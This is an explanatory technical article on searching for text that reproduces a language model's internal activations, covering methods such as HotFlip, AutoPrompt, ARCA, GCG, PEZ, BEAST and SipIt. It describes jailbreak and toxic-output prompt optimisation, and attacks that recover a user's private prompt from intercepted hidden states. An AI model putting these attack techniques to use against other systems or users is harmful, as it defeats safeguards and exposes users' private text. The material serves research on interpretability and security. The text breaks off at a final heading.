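# Searching for input text that reproduces a target internal activation

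## What does it mean to search for text that reproduces an activation?

A language model converts text into long lists of internal numbers, called activations, and computes with them to predict the next word or piece of a word. Anyone who has the model can easily record the activations a text produces by running the text through it. The reverse problem is to start from an activation and find a text that makes the model produce it. No formula does this, so most methods guess a text, measure how far its activation is from the target, change the text and measure again.

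An eavesdropper who has intercepted activations may search for such text to recover the original input, while a researcher may search for it to learn what an activation represents. Their methods overlap heavily, but a good result for the eavesdropper can be useless to the researcher.

### From tokens to hidden states

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table maps each token's ID number to a vector, called the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a Transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received. Each token position therefore carries a running sum, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The value of the residual stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state. In Pythia-12B, an open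 model studied in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), a hidden state is a list of 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at position *t* depends only on the tokens up to and including *t* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*). Therefore, only the state at the last token can carry information about the whole text.

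Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, often assume that a model represents a feature, meaning a property of its input such as being in French, as a direction in the space of hidden states. The inner product of the hidden state with that direction then measures how strongly the feature is present. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) summarises the usual view that a model represents far more features than a hidden state has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. The directions also need not line up with any single coordinate.

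A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for finding these directions. It is a second network that learns to express a hidden state as a sum of a few active directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called an SAE latent, and its strength on a given text is a single number, which is zero for most texts. SAE latents tend to track one property more cleanly than individual neurons do, but identifying that property requires a separate check.

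### What the search aims at

The fullest target is every hidden state of a text at one layer. Write $h_t(x)$ for the hidden state that text $x$ produces at position $t$, and $h_t^*$ for the target there. The search looks for the text $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t(x') - h_t^* \rVert^2 .$$

Słowikowski and Majewski minimise the mean squared error one position at a time, on the last layer of GPT-2. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) allows either a norm or the cosine distance. Left-to-right processing makes this target much easier to match. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so a search can find that token before moving to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every token at each of 12 positions takes at most 600,000 trials, compared with about 2.4 × 10<sup>56</sup> for trying every 12-token text.

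A search may instead have just one vector to go on. This could be the hidden state at the last token, or a sentence embedding, the single vector that an encoder model computes for a whole passage so that a search engine can compare passages. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, minimise the squared distance to the target vector over all possible word sequences. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, maximise the cosine similarity:

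$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{h(x') \cdot h^*}{\lVert h(x') \rVert \, \lVert h^* \rVert} .$$

Cosine similarity compares only direction, so two vectors can score perfectly and still differ in length. The larger difficulty is that all the tokens jointly determine the one vector, so the search can no longer confirm them one by one.

The smallest target is a single number, the strength of one feature. Here the search usually has no particular value to hit and simply pushes the number up:

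$$\max_{x'} f(x'), \qquad \text{for instance } f(x') = v \cdot h_T(x') ,$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction and $T$ the last position. Cardoso and colleagues take $f$ to be the strength of an SAE latent. Thompson and colleagues apply the same objective to neurons and to random directions in the residual stream. For the random directions they first subtract the mean from the hidden state and divide by the standard deviation.

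Reproducing an activation is a different goal from maximising a feature, although both can use the same formula with a different loss. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) does this for image models, with a squared distance for inversion and a negative inner product for activation maximisation. A search that brings the distance to zero has matched the target and can stop. This is possible only if some text produces the target, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that hidden states altered by adding a steering vector almost surely have no such text. An inner product has no known maximum, so a score of 8 means little until one knows what ordinary text scores. A hidden state can also have a high inner product with $v$ without being close to $v$, because fixing the inner product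 constrains one dimension of a 5,120-dimensional space and leaves the other 5,119 free.

Matching a model's output is a different task. A jailbreak search, for example, looks for a prompt that makes a model write a sentence it would normally refuse to write. Thompson and colleagues point out that such attacks use much the same optimisation as their own work and differ mainly in targeting the model's output instead of its internal state. The usual output targets are easy to meet because many different hidden states make the same token the most likely. The complete probability distribution over next tokens would be a far stricter target. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that any two different prompts almost surely give different distributions.

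### How many texts fit one activation?

The choice of target affects how many texts can share the same value. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log<sub>2</sub> 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a 12-token text carries about 187 bits, and there are about 2<sup>187</sup> such texts. A hidden state of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 81,920 bits, more than 400 times as many as the text carries. A single 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so on average about 2<sup>171</sup> texts must share each one. If that number is an SAE latent, far more texts than average share the value zero, because most texts don't activate the latent.

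Assuming that the original was ordinary prose helps only somewhat. Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of 12-token slices of the Pile, a large text corpus, at an average of 3.7 nats per token, or about 5.3 bits. Twelve tokens of typical text therefore carry roughly 64 bits instead of 187. A 16-bit scalar still leaves about 2<sup>48</sup> plausible texts per value, and a better search can't determine which of them was the original.

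Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) made the same calculation in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits has 32,768 bits, enough in theory for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. They then tested how much of that capacity a model can use, by optimising one input vector until a frozen model reproduced a chosen text with at least 99 per cent of the tokens right. Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have this size, reproduced 512 tokens of book text and 316 tokens of random words. The input vectors could take any value, so these figures are only a loose guide to the hidden states that a text produces. They do suggest that the theoretical limit is several times higher than what a model can use, but twelve tokens is far below even the smaller figure.

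Even if there is room to give each text its own vector, a model could in principle map every text to the same one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that this doesn't happen in left-to-right Transformers with smooth components and randomly drawn initial weights: two different prompts have different hidden states at the last token with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same last-token state.

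The proof treats activations as real numbers of unlimited precision. Under that assumption, even a scalar could identify the text, because almost every direction has a different inner product with each vector in a finite set of distinct vectors. In practice, computers round each number to about 16 bits, so a single number cannot distinguish 2<sup>187</sup> texts. A hidden state of 5,120 such numbers can, which is why a close match to the whole hidden state can identify a text even though a match to a scalar cannot.

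That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "close". Two texts may have different but very similar hidden states, and a search with a loose tolerance will accept both. Suppose the tolerance is so wide that only 2<sup>100</sup> groups of texts remain distinguishable. Each group then contains 2<sup>87</sup> texts on average, and the vector no longer identifies the original. Song and Raghunathan found a version of this problem in deep encoders, where different word sequences with similar meanings can map to the same representation.

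### Recovering a text and interpreting a representation

Dong and colleagues describe a setting in which a user's device runs the early layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server, which computes the rest. The user's words never leave the device, yet the server may be able to reconstruct them. An eavesdropper wants the actual tokens, in order, so the reconstruction can be scored against the prompt the user typed.

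The original text matches its own embedding perfectly, but among imperfect reconstructions, a closer match does not always mean more words in common with the original. Zhang and colleagues searched for texts whose sentence embeddings matched those of 32-token passages. They then gave the results to a correction model trained to predict the original from several imperfect candidates, without access to the target vector. With an encoder called GTE, the search alone reached a cosine similarity of 97.15 out of 100, but its word overlap with the original (an F1 score, also out of 100) was only 38.10. Correction raised the overlap to 52.93 and lowered the similarity to 94.36. With another encoder, GTE-Qwen, correction raised the overlap from 22.95 to 50.41 and lowered the similarity from 90.25 to 80.80.

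Researchers often already know the text that produced an activation and want to learn which of its properties the activation encodes. Recovering the exact text does not answer that question. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) give an example in *InverseScope*. If "Mary is a doctor" and "Alice is a doctor" produce activations close to that of "John is a doctor", and "John hates apples" produces one far away, then the activation plausibly encodes the profession and not the name. Their method weights each text by how close its activation is to the target and looks for what the heavily weighted texts have in common. Instead of searching for the texts, it draws them from a learned inverter, a network trained on pairs of texts and activations.

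Allowing a tolerance undermines recovery of the original text, but it makes this kind of interpretation possible. The interpretation is based on the preimage, the set of texts that produce the activation within a stated tolerance, and on how those texts vary. Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the same reasoning to images, using the differences among images that share one code to show what the network has discarded. The tolerance is therefore part of the finding. A narrow enough tolerance makes even the name "John" count as encoded, while a wide enough one leaves the texts with so little in common that the activation seems to encode almost nothing.

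Interpreting an activation, in turn, does little to help the eavesdropper recover the text. Learning that an activation encodes a profession doesn't reveal the person's name. Maximising a feature is even further from recovering text, because there may be no original text, and a text that scores very high may not contain what a reader would take the feature to represent.

### From images to text

Searching for inputs that excite part of a network is an older idea than today's language models. Mahendran and Vedaldi trace this technique, activation maximisation, back to networks trained on handwritten digits, and describe how Simonyan and colleagues later applied it to large image classifiers. The search starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to excite the chosen unit, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats. This works because a pixel's brightness can change gradually,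 whereas tokens are discrete and close ID numbers don't indicate similar tokens. One can compute a gradient for a token's embedding, but a step along it usually ends at a vector that belongs to no token. Song and Raghunathan worked around this by letting each position hold a weighted average of all the word vectors during the optimisation, then choosing the word with the largest weight. That final choice can undo the gains from optimisation. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2018 attempt by Bäuerle and Wexler on the language model BERT, in which replacing the optimised vectors with the nearest tokens could leave the feature barely active. The method Thompson and colleagues propose keeps real tokens throughout and uses gradients only to suggest which swaps to test.

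## How can gradients guide a search over discrete tokens?

A 12-token text over a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it by a single token. Running the model on all of them would find the best swap, but the search would have to repeat this for every change. Gradients can estimate the effect of all 600,000 swaps with far less computation. This takes one forward pass to compute the activations and one backward pass to compute how the objective responds to small changes in the input. The estimates are rough, so most of the methods below use them only to choose a shortlist, and then run the model on swaps from it.

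### Estimating the effect of a swap

A lookup by ID number isn't differentiable, so the search uses a multiplication instead, as Cardoso and colleagues explain. A one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for all the others. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per token, picks out that token's row. This gives the same embedding as the lookup, but one can now differentiate the objective with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector, including the zeros.

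Write $g$ for the gradient of the objective $f$ with respect to the embedding at one position. By the chain rule, the derivative for the entry belonging to token $b$ is $g \cdot E_b$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ takes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is

$$f(x_{a \to b}) - f(x) \approx g \cdot (E_b - E_a).$$

All the candidates for a position replace the same token $a$, so ranking them requires only $g \cdot E_b$. Multiplying $E$ by $g$ once scores the whole vocabulary. Changing the target changes only $g$. To activate a feature strongly, the search uses the gradient of the feature's strength as $g$ and selects the tokens with the highest scores. To match a hidden state, it uses the gradient of the squared distance and selects the tokens with the most negative scores.

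Two-dimensional embeddings are enough to show how the estimate goes wrong. Suppose the current token $a$ sits at $(0, 0)$ and the objective, as a function of the embedding, is $f(x, y) = x + 0.5y - 0.4x^2$. The gradient at $a$ is $(1, 0.5)$. There are two candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| $c$ | (1, 1.5) | 1.75 | 1.35 |

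The estimate ranks $b$ first, although $c$ gives more than three times the gain. It omits the term $-0.4x^2$, which lowers the gain by 1.6 at $b$ and 0.4 at $c$. This term hardly matters close to $a$. A quarter of the way to $b$, at $(0.5, 0)$, the estimate is 0.5 and the true gain is 0.4. But no token has an embedding there, so a token search has to jump the full distance to another embedding, whereas ordinary training can take arbitrarily small steps. Running one extra forward pass for each candidate would correct the ranking.

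### From HotFlip to GCG

The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to fool text classifiers by changing a few characters. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classification of a news story about Soweto from World, at 57 per cent confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95 per cent. To combine several changes, *HotFlip* uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly edited texts and extends each of them. It scores each sequence of edits by adding up the estimated gains, with a fresh gradient after every edit. With a beam of ten texts and up to a tenth of the characters changed, the method made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90 per cent confidence on more than 90 per cent of the texts. However, it chooses edits by the estimate alone, so a greedy version would pick $b$ in the example above.

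Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added a check on the gradient estimates. They searched for a few trigger words that, placed after a film review, lead a model to fill in a blank with a word revealing whether the review is positive. At each step, the search shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on all $k$ versions and keeps the best. Making the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and testing it takes another $k$ forward passes, with $k$ set to 10 or 100 in the film-review experiments. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes an implementation that picks one position at random at each step and ignores any candidate that doesn't reduce the loss. The best trigger that Shin and colleagues found for the model RoBERTa, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", raised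 accuracy to 91 per cent, from 85 per cent with a prompt they had written by hand.

A search can also improve the estimate before testing any tokens. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) proposes ARCA, which computes the gradient with several randomly chosen tokens in the position and averages the results. In the example, the gradient is $(1, 0.5)$ at $a$, $(-0.6, 0.5)$ at $b$ and $(0.2, 0.5)$ at $c$. The average is $(0.2, 0.5)$, which gives $b$ an estimate of 0.4 and $c$ an estimate of 0.95, so $c$ now comes first. The computer can calculate these gradients in parallel as one batch. ARCA still tests the best-ranked tokens exactly, because an average slope is still an approximation.

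Jones and colleagues tested this by searching for prompts that make GPT-2 produce a chosen toxic phrase. Among the three-token phrases for which at least one run of any method found a prompt, ARCA succeeded 58 per cent of the time and AutoPrompt 29 per cent. They attribute the difference to the averaging, because ARCA's other features help when the output can also vary, and here it was fixed. Excluding the phrases that no run solved raises both figures. Across all the three-token phrases, every method failed more often than it succeeded.

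Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way of finding jailbreaks, goes back to a single gradient at the current token and spreads its tests over the whole prompt. Following the account that Thompson and colleagues give, it works like this:

1. Start from a prompt of fixed length, either random or supplied by the user.
2. Run the model forward and backward once, which gives an estimate for every vocabulary token at every position.
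3. At each position, keep the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
4. Make a batch of new prompts. For each one, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on the whole batch and keep the prompt with the best true score.
6. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Thompson and colleagues use 12 positions and $k = 512$, so the shortlist contains 6,144 swaps, about 1 per cent of the 600,000. They make 32 new versions of each prompt per round, so a round tests only about one in 190 of the shortlisted swaps. In their account, the old prompt doesn't compete with the new ones in step 5, so a round can lower the score. The AutoPrompt implementation just described would not allow this.

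That freedom helps only a little with the main weakness of all these methods, which is that they change one token at a time. Suppose a feature responds to a surname that the tokenizer splits into two pieces, but not to either piece alone. Swapping in one piece doesn't raise the score, so nothing guides the search toward the full surname. Thompson and colleagues report that GCG often gets stuck in local optima, meaning prompts that no available swap improves although better prompts exist.

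GCG works with any objective that has a gradient. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) uses it to imitate a prompt's behaviour. The method samples continuations that the model generates after a normal prompt, then searches for a different prompt that makes those continuations as likely as the original did. The search loop is the same except for the loss in steps 2 and 5.

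### Optimising vectors first and choosing tokens afterwards

The alternative is to let the input vary continuously, follow the gradient in small steps as one would for an image, and convert the result into tokens at the end. Small steps avoid the error in the swap estimate, but the conversion becomes the difficult part.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared several ways of doing this on a small recurrent network trained on image captions. The simplest is to optimise the embeddings directly and then replace each one with its nearest real word. The optimised embeddings ended up far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the closest. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Gradient ascent settles at $x = 1.25$ but pushes $y$ up without limit, because the objective keeps rising with $y$.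 At $(1.25, 10)$ the score is 5.625, but the nearest token, $c$, scores only 1.35, so projection lowers the score by about three quarters. Projection still finds the best token in this example, but there is little reason to expect that in a space of a thousand dimensions at a cosine similarity of 0.24.

Song and Raghunathan optimised a weighted average of word vectors, which keeps the input closer to the vocabulary. Such a mixture can still score higher than any of the tokens in it. If $a$ and $b$ were the only tokens available, an input of 37.5 per cent $a$ and 62.5 per cent $b$ would score 0.625, but rounding it to $b$ would lower the score to 0.4.

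The Gumbel-softmax method tries to remove the mixing gradually. It takes the weights $p$, adds random noise $n$ to their logarithms, and divides by a temperature $\tau$ before turning the result back into weights:

$$p' = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p + n}{\tau}\right).$$

The noise makes the search try different tokens. A high temperature spreads the weight over many tokens and a low one concentrates it on a few, so lowering the temperature during the run should keep the loss from the final rounding small. Among the methods that Poerner and colleagues tested, only this one beat a search through the caption corpus for the most activating five-word phrase. For one neuron, the best phrase in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44, and the optimised phrase "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.46.

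The success didn't carry over reliably to a Transformer. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020; dated 2018 by Thompson and colleagues) applied Gumbel-softmax to neurons in BERT. Each run started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, so matching the starting activation should have been easy, but many runs ended below it. The method sometimes failed even when it could change only one word.

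With only one word free, it was possible to try the whole vocabulary in that position and see what the method had missed. In one case the best word was "hands". The optimisation gave it a very low weight early on and could not return to it as the temperature fell. The remaining candidates were the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. In another case the neuron responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the words with the closest embeddings. A gradient can lead towards a token only if activation rises along the way, and for a neuron this specific, activation barely rises until the input is very close to the preferred token's embedding.

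Getting the continuous part of the search to converge seems easier than getting from its result to an actual token. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) ran activation maximisation on 924 single neurons in BERT, each with a one-word input, and found that the activation reliably levelled off within the 5,000 steps allotted. However, a stable maximum in the continuous space may not be near any token.

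Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they targeted the activations of an entire BERT layer. They saved these activations for a sentence, started from a random sentence of the same length, and minimised the difference between the two sentences' activations. This worked relatively well, and better in early layers than in late ones. Some of the errors were near-synonyms, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites". A likely reason for the improvement is that a whole layer provides information about every position, whereas a single neuron may depend on only one word.

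Some methods project onto real tokens after every update instead of only at the end, but this can leave the search stuck. In the two-dimensional example, with steps of half the gradient, the first step goes from $a$ to $(0.5, 0.25)$. The nearest token is still $a$, so projection cancels the step and the search repeats it forever. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called PEZ that avoids this. PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens, and applies the update to the continuous copy. In the example, the copy would stay at $(0.5, 0.25)$, and the next step, with the same gradient, would take it to $(1, 0.5)$, where the nearest token is $c$.

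PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, an idea borrowed from training neural networks whose weights may take only a few values. In that setting, keeping a continuous copy gives higher accuracy than rounding after each step. PEZ also always measures the loss on real tokens. The PEZ paper cites earlier evidence that a soft prompt (a set of freely optimised input vectors) performs much worse if it is rounded to its nearest tokens only after optimisation has finished.

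In one experiment, Wen and colleagues searched for text that matches an activation. They used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared vector space, to compute a target vector from an image, and used PEZ to look for text with a high cosine similarity to it. They then gave the text to an image generator and compared the new image with the original using another, larger CLIP model. On one set of photographs and paintings, eight tokens from PEZ scored 0.697, while a tool that adds phrases from a large curated bank to a machine-written caption scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens. The text from PEZ mixed real words with gibberish, though for a picture of a campfire under the stars it included "campfire" and "milkyway". Longer prompts matched the target vector more closely, but prompts of about 16 tokens produced the images most similar to the originals, so some of the closer match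 must have come from fitting peculiarities of the encoder used in the search.

Continuous methods have done badly when the target is a precise output. In the test with three-token phrases, Jones and colleagues also ran GBDA, an attack based on Gumbel-softmax. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for AutoPrompt and 58 per cent for ARCA.

### Beam search without gradients

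A search doesn't need gradients if it has another way to propose tokens. BEAST, a jailbreak method that Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024, samples them from the language model's predictions. Cardoso and colleagues reduce it to a plain beam search. The search holds $k_1$ texts, extends each with $k_2$ different sampled next tokens, scores all $k_1 \times k_2$ results, keeps the best $k_1$ and repeats. Each forward pass both scores a text and supplies the predictions for extending it, and there are no backward passes. In their experiments $k_1$ was 128 and $k_2$ was 32, so the search could compare 4,096 texts at each of ten steps.

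Sampling from the model's predictions keeps the search among fairly plausible continuations, so it may never try an unusual token that the feature needs. Adding tokens only at the end is also a limitation. If the search measures a feature at the last token, each new token changes where the feature is measured. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a feature that fires only on the token "foo". The beam would fill up with "foo foo foo". A better text might have a single "foo" after a more suitable context, but an append-only search can't go back and edit that context.

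They compared the two approaches on 486 SAE latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4 per cent of the latents and BEAST on 43.6 per cent. GCG did better in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. For many latents, only one of the two methods failed, so a single method's failure is weak evidence that a latent is hard to activate.

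### How reliable is the gradient estimate?

If the estimate were accurate, the tokens with the best gradient ranks would improve the score most often. Cardoso and colleagues checked this on 50 latents from all six layers. For each latent, they revisited the prompts produced by its best and worst GCG runs. At each prompt, they tried 64 swaps drawn from the top 1,024 tokens by gradient and another 64 drawn from the model's predictions. They recorded which swaps raised the activation, by how much, and the new token's gradient rank.

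Within the top 1,024, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the top ranks held a disproportionate share of the total gain. The even spread fits GCG's random sampling from a long shortlist. Testing only the few best-ranked tokens would favour the occasional large gain but miss most of the swaps that help.

The gradient helps somewhat to separate promising tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, but it does little to order the promising ones. The improvements were spread evenly across ranks in a comparison where every token had already made the shortlist. Among tokens sampled uniformly from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common at the better ranks.

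Gradient ranking also misses some useful swaps. Among the improving swaps that came from the model's own predictions, many had excellent gradient ranks, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. A search that relies on the gradient alone would almost never test those tokens, which is one reason the paper's method, ADAPT, also uses swaps proposed by the model.

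GCG's outcome depends on luck because its gradient estimate is noisy and it samples at random. To measure how much, Cardoso and colleagues took 50 latents from the last three layers, weighted towards difficult ones, and ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. They expressed each result as a fraction of the top dataset activation, which is the latent's highest activation on any passage in a scanned corpus. Among three runs with the same settings and starting prompt, the gap between the best and worst had a median of 0.20, so one run might reach 70 per cent of the top dataset activation and another 90. More runs would tend to widen the gap.

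One of the two starting prompts was text generated by a language model, and the other was a string of random tokens. The generated prompt led to higher activations in 62 per cent of configurations, which is modest support for starting from model-written text. However, the authors chose these two prompts because they had given the best and the worst average results among six in an earlier experiment, so the figure doesn't measure how generated prompts in general compare with random ones.

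A low score from a single search is hard to interpret. The feature may be difficult to activate with a short text, or the first few token swaps may have led the search to a poor local optimum. Repeating the search from several different starting texts helps to distinguish these cases, though even consistent failure doesn't prove that no better text exists.

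## Can search recover the text behind a full set of hidden states?

Search can recover short texts exactly from the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer, often in under a minute for a small model. This is possible because the model processes text from left to right, so the search can confirm each token before moving to the next.

A text of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ therefore takes at most $N|V|$ trials instead of $|V|^N$, so the maximum grows linearly with the length of the text rather than exponentially. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is at most a million trials instead of about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$. If the tokens are tried in random order, the right one turns up halfway through the vocabulary on average, so the expected number of trials is about 500,000.

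### How SipIt works

Nikolaou and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the hidden states at every position of one layer, the model's weights up to that layer, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It works like this:

1. Start with an empty text.
2. Propose a token for the next position that the search hasn't yet tried there.
3. Run the model on the recovered text plus the proposed token, and read off the hidden state at the new position.
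4. If this state is within $\varepsilon$ of the observed one, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Gradients affect only the order in which SipIt proposes tokens. SipIt puts a continuous vector in place of the unknown token, computes how to change it to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, and takes a small step. It then proposes the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. After every 50 proposals, it moves the vector onto the nearest untried embedding to keep the search stable. Unlike in GCG, a misleading gradient can slow the search but can't cause a wrong answer, because the search will reach the right token by the time it has tried the whole vocabulary.

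The test in step 4 is reliable if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at this position. If $\varepsilon < \Delta/2$, no observed state can be within $\varepsilon$ of two candidates' states. For example, with $\Delta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, an observed state that matches one token's state must be at least 1.1 away from every other token's state. The searcher doesn't know $\Delta$ in advance, so Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token in the vocabulary matches, or setting it from the states of known texts. Testing every token and taking the closest match would remove the need for a tolerance, but each position would require the full 50,000 trials.

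The injectivity theorem holds at every layer, so it guarantees that $\Delta$ is above zero. It requires real-analyticity, a strong form of smoothness. The activation functions in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral are real-analytic, but ReLU isn't, because it has a corner at zero. The random initial weights must also come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and the gradient-descent step sizes must be between 0 and 1.

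The theorem gives no lower limit for $\Delta$, so only measurement can show whether a practical tolerance exists. In GPT-2 small, Nikolaou and colleagues compared 1,000 possible next tokens after each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between any two of the resulting states averaged 1.85 at the first layer and 4.64 at the last. The full vocabulary has about 2,500 times as many pairs, so its smallest distance is probably lower.

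SipIt recovered every token in its main test, which used GPT-2 small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens. Ninety prompts were sentences and ten were random strings of tokens. It took 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took about 65 minutes, so the gradient made the search roughly 140 times faster. PEZ, the method that keeps a continuous copy of a prompt, was adapted to the same loss, but it recovered nothing and took 102 minutes on average.

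On 150 longer prompts of 100 tokens each, SipIt again recovered the text exactly, taking about two minutes per prompt. At each position it tried around 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary in both models, or about 70 of Mistral-7B's 32,000 tokens and 280 of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 128,000. The gradient greatly reduces the number of tokens SipIt has to try, but that number still grows in proportion to the vocabulary.

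### Committing to a token only once

SipIt tests a real token after every gradient step. Słowikowski and Majewski studied a search that stays continuous for longer. It optimises a continuous embedding separately for each position, using the last-layer states of GPT-2 small, and then converts it to a token. An earlier attack, *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), also optimised continuous embeddings before converting them to tokens.

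At each position, a standard optimiser called Adam adjusts the vector for up to $K$ steps, stopping early if the mean squared error falls below $10^{-4}$. The search then lists the $C$ tokens with the nearest embeddings and runs the model on them in order of distance. It commits to the first token that reproduces the target state within a tolerance. If none does, it commits to the nearest one and carries on regardless. All the prompts in their tests were 10 tokens long:

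| Setting | Steps ($K$) | Candidates ($C$) | Source of prompts | Prompts | Recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 100 | 10.0% | 11.1 |
| Fast | 600 | 100 | C4 (web text) | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 (web text) | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 (web text) | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

The authors attribute the rise from 66.9 to 97.5 per cent to the longer candidate list, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate run with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates, the search recovered about 84 per cent. This suggests the extra steps contributed at least as much as the extra candidates, although the runs may have used different prompts.

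Part of the high score comes from brute force, because a list of 10,000 candidates covers about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. If the list covered the whole vocabulary, the search would find the right token no matter how badly the optimiser had done, provided the earlier tokens were right.

Słowikowski and Majewski then ran the released SipIt code on 100 of the same C4 prompts. SipIt recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method, a continuous search, recovered 73 per cent at 17.8 seconds per token in the baseline setting and 96 per cent at 30.6 seconds per token in the high-accuracy setting. SipIt can stop as soon as a real token matches, whereas the continuous search keeps refining a vector that may already be close to the right embedding. SipIt also continues through the vocabulary, while the continuous search stops after $C$ candidates.

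The main benefit the authors claim for committing once is a way to detect failure without seeing the original text. After each commitment, they measure the error between the chosen token's state and the target, and keep a running total. For prompts recovered exactly, the total stayed around $10^{-11}$. A wrong token made it jump, and by the end of the prompt the totals for exact and failed recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. The position of the jump shows where the recovery first went wrong.

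This is useful but doesn't seem to require a continuous search. SipIt measures the same kind of error before it accepts a token, so with a tight tolerance, a failed recovery would show up as a position where no token in the vocabulary passes.

### How errors spread

After one wrong token, the search runs the model on the wrong prefix. Even the correct next token then produces the wrong state, so matching states is no longer a reliable way to find it. In the baseline runs, about 149 of the 450 prompts failed, and Słowikowski and Majewski counted 542 wrong tokens, an average of between three and four per failed prompt.

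Attacks that reconstruct text from training gradients have the same weakness. *TIGER* (2026) recovers each sequence token by token and reports that if the first token is wrong, the attack often fails on the rest of the sequence.

Small error rates therefore matter a lot for longer texts. A search that recovers 97.5 per cent of 10-token prompts gets about 99.7 per cent of tokens right, given a correct prefix. At that rate, it would recover about 78 per cent of 100-token texts. The baseline setting, at about 96 per cent per token, would recover fewer than 2 per cent. Real results would probably be worse, because the optimiser converged more slowly at later positions. When the running total of the error jumps, the search could return to the position of the jump and test the rest of the vocabulary there before continuing.

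Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, and the most frequent failures included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the embeddings of common function words lying close together, so that a small remaining error can leave the vector nearer to the wrong word. They conclude that names, technical terms and digits are easier to recover, and suggest that the same may be true of random passwords.

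The explanation is plausible, but the counts are weaker evidence for it than they look. Function words are the most common words in English, so they would lead a list of failures even if every token were equally hard to recover. Some of them may have failed only because an earlier token was wrong. SipIt's timings also weakly support the explanation. It took an average of 107 seconds for random strings of 100 tokens, 129 for Wikipedia text and 146 for text from GPT-2's training data, but times varied widely within each group.

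### Partial, rounded and noisy states

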